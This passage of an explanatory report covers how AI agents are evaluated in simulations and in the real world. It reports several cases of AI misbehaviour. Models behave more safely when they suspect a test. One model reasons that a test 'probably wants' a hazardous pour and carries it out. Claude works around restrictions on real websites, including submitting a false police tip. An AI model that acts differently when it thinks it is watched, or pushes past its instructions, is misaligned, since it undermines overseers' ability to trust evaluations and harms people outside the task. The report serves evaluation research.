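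Herding appeared in both markets, so it doesn't require play money or an unlimited supply of new tokens. It could still come from something the markets had in common, such as traders that were all language models reading shared market data. To test the effect of money, an operator could run two copies of one market and randomly assign users to real or play money.

### When a model suspects a test

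A model can infer from its prompt that someone is testing it, and may behave differently as a result. *SayDo* (2026) looked for this in simulated robot tasks that involved a hazard. Where the model's reasoning was visible, it suggested that the model suspected a test in 19 percent of the episodes that required a single reply and 6 percent of those in which the model kept acting and seeing results. Most of these cases came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39 percent of the others. Two other open models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test.

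If models are more careful when they suspect they are being tested, tests like these will underestimate how often they act unsafely in real use. But an obvious hazard could explain both the suspicion and the caution, because it looks like part of a test and is also easy to refuse. In *SayDo*, suspicion had no consistent effect on what models did. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the correct response in a test, but that the test "probably wants the pour done", and it poured the liquid.

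Upstox describes an Anthropic report that found that suspecting a test had a "moderate effect" on Claude Opus 4.6, which generally made it comply more with safety expectations. Anthropic concluded that it could still learn about important problems, partly because it also examined the model's internal workings and its behaviour in pilot deployments. An effect of that size makes test results weaker evidence, but they are still useful.

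A model's suspicion that it is being tested is difficult to measure. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) asked models whether they were in a test, and found that they treated the question itself as a sign of one. *Propensity Inference* (2026) used a language model to search transcripts for unprompted suspicion. Human reviewers found that all the cases it flagged in models other than Claude were false or ambiguous. A lack of visible suspicion is also weak evidence that a model has none, because some models reveal little of their reasoning.

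The description of a task can change behaviour even if the model doesn't detect that it is being tested. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) had agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Cooperation changed significantly depending on whether the game was described in neutral, moral or risk-related language, although the payoffs stayed the same. In games between two agents, changing the format of their character descriptions lowered cooperation by 76 percentage points. An experimenter who had tried only one format could easily have mistaken an effect of the prompt for a general fact about how agents cooperate.

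A model can also make the opposite mistake and act on the real world while its prompt describes a simulation. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, this happened in security tests of Claude after a configuration error connected supposedly isolated models to the internet.

### Was the simulation closed?

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) uses the term *permeability* for the extent to which a simulated economy and the outside world affect each other. In a simulated town where coins buy only bread and houses, a collapse in the price of bread harms nobody outside. If users can exchange coins for dollars, the collapse costs them real money. The outside world can also affect the town, as when users who have lost their jobs sell their coins and cause a collapse there.

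Tomašev and colleagues argue that a fully sealed agent economy would be useless, because its value depends on some exchange with the human economy. But failures in an open one could spread to the human economy, a danger they compare to the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden market collapse. An agent economy's permeability (how open it is to the human economy) is also hard to control, because it results from many people's choices.

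DX Terminal kept its currency and tokens inside DXRG's own system, so losses stayed in the game, although about 3,500 people still sent in instructions. DX Terminal Pro let money move in and out. Isolating a simulation makes failures harmless, but it also removes outside pressures that agents will face later.

An evaluation can affect the real world even if no money is involved, because an agent with a web browser can act on real websites. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, including some run by US federal, state and local government agencies. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), Anthropic described most of the cases as "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction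 instead of stopping.

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. It submitted a false tip on a police site about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model's instructions ruled out steps such as logging in or sharing personal information, but didn't forbid submitting forms. Based on the transcript, Anthropic said the model seemed to be producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone. The missing prohibition would have done no harm on a sealed copy of the website, but it left the instructions underspecified for a real one.

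A spam filter caught the tip before it reached investigators. Anthropic judged that the incidents had minimal real-world impact, but it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and said it was changing its training. Philadelphia's police department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

These incidents happened on real websites, so they are direct evidence that Claude can overstep its instructions outside a simulation. They are a poor guide to how often this happens, because a list of incidents leaves out the runs in which nothing went wrong. Cutting off internet access will make later evaluations safer, but also less like the work many people give their agents.

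### What simulations do better

In a simulation, researchers can repeat a situation as often as they like, and the Princeton measures of consistency require repeated runs. Nobody can rerun a live event such as the rush into FEET to see whether the same agents would behave differently.

Failures in a simulation also cost users no money. For example, DX Terminal Pro's test agents rushed to sell because they had misread the payout, but they were not trading with users' funds.

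Simulations are especially useful for finding causes, because researchers can change one factor and keep the rest the same. The benchmark Gaia2, for example, can deliver an unexpected email at a chosen moment. Wang and colleagues compared three games with different stories. They cleared the agent's context between stages and carried over only its last answer, which kept early advantages from building up and made differences between the stories easier to interpret. Comparing a real hospital with a real computer help desk would be harder to interpret, because they differ in far more than their stories.

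Barton and colleagues likewise say that their strongest evidence about causes comes from the situations replayed before the launch. The 21 days of live trading showed what happened when people entrusted agents with their own money, but provided much less evidence about why.

Simulated users can also be good enough for comparing agents, even if they inflate every agent's success rate. The ranking will be right if the inflation is about the same for all agents, but it may not be. Suppose one agent asks for missing facts and succeeds 70 percent of the time with any customer. Another never asks, and succeeds 80 percent of the time with customers who volunteer everything but 50 percent of the time with those who don't. The second agent would rank higher in a test where the simulated customers volunteer everything, even though the first would do better with real people who don't.

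Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking and main conclusions hold.
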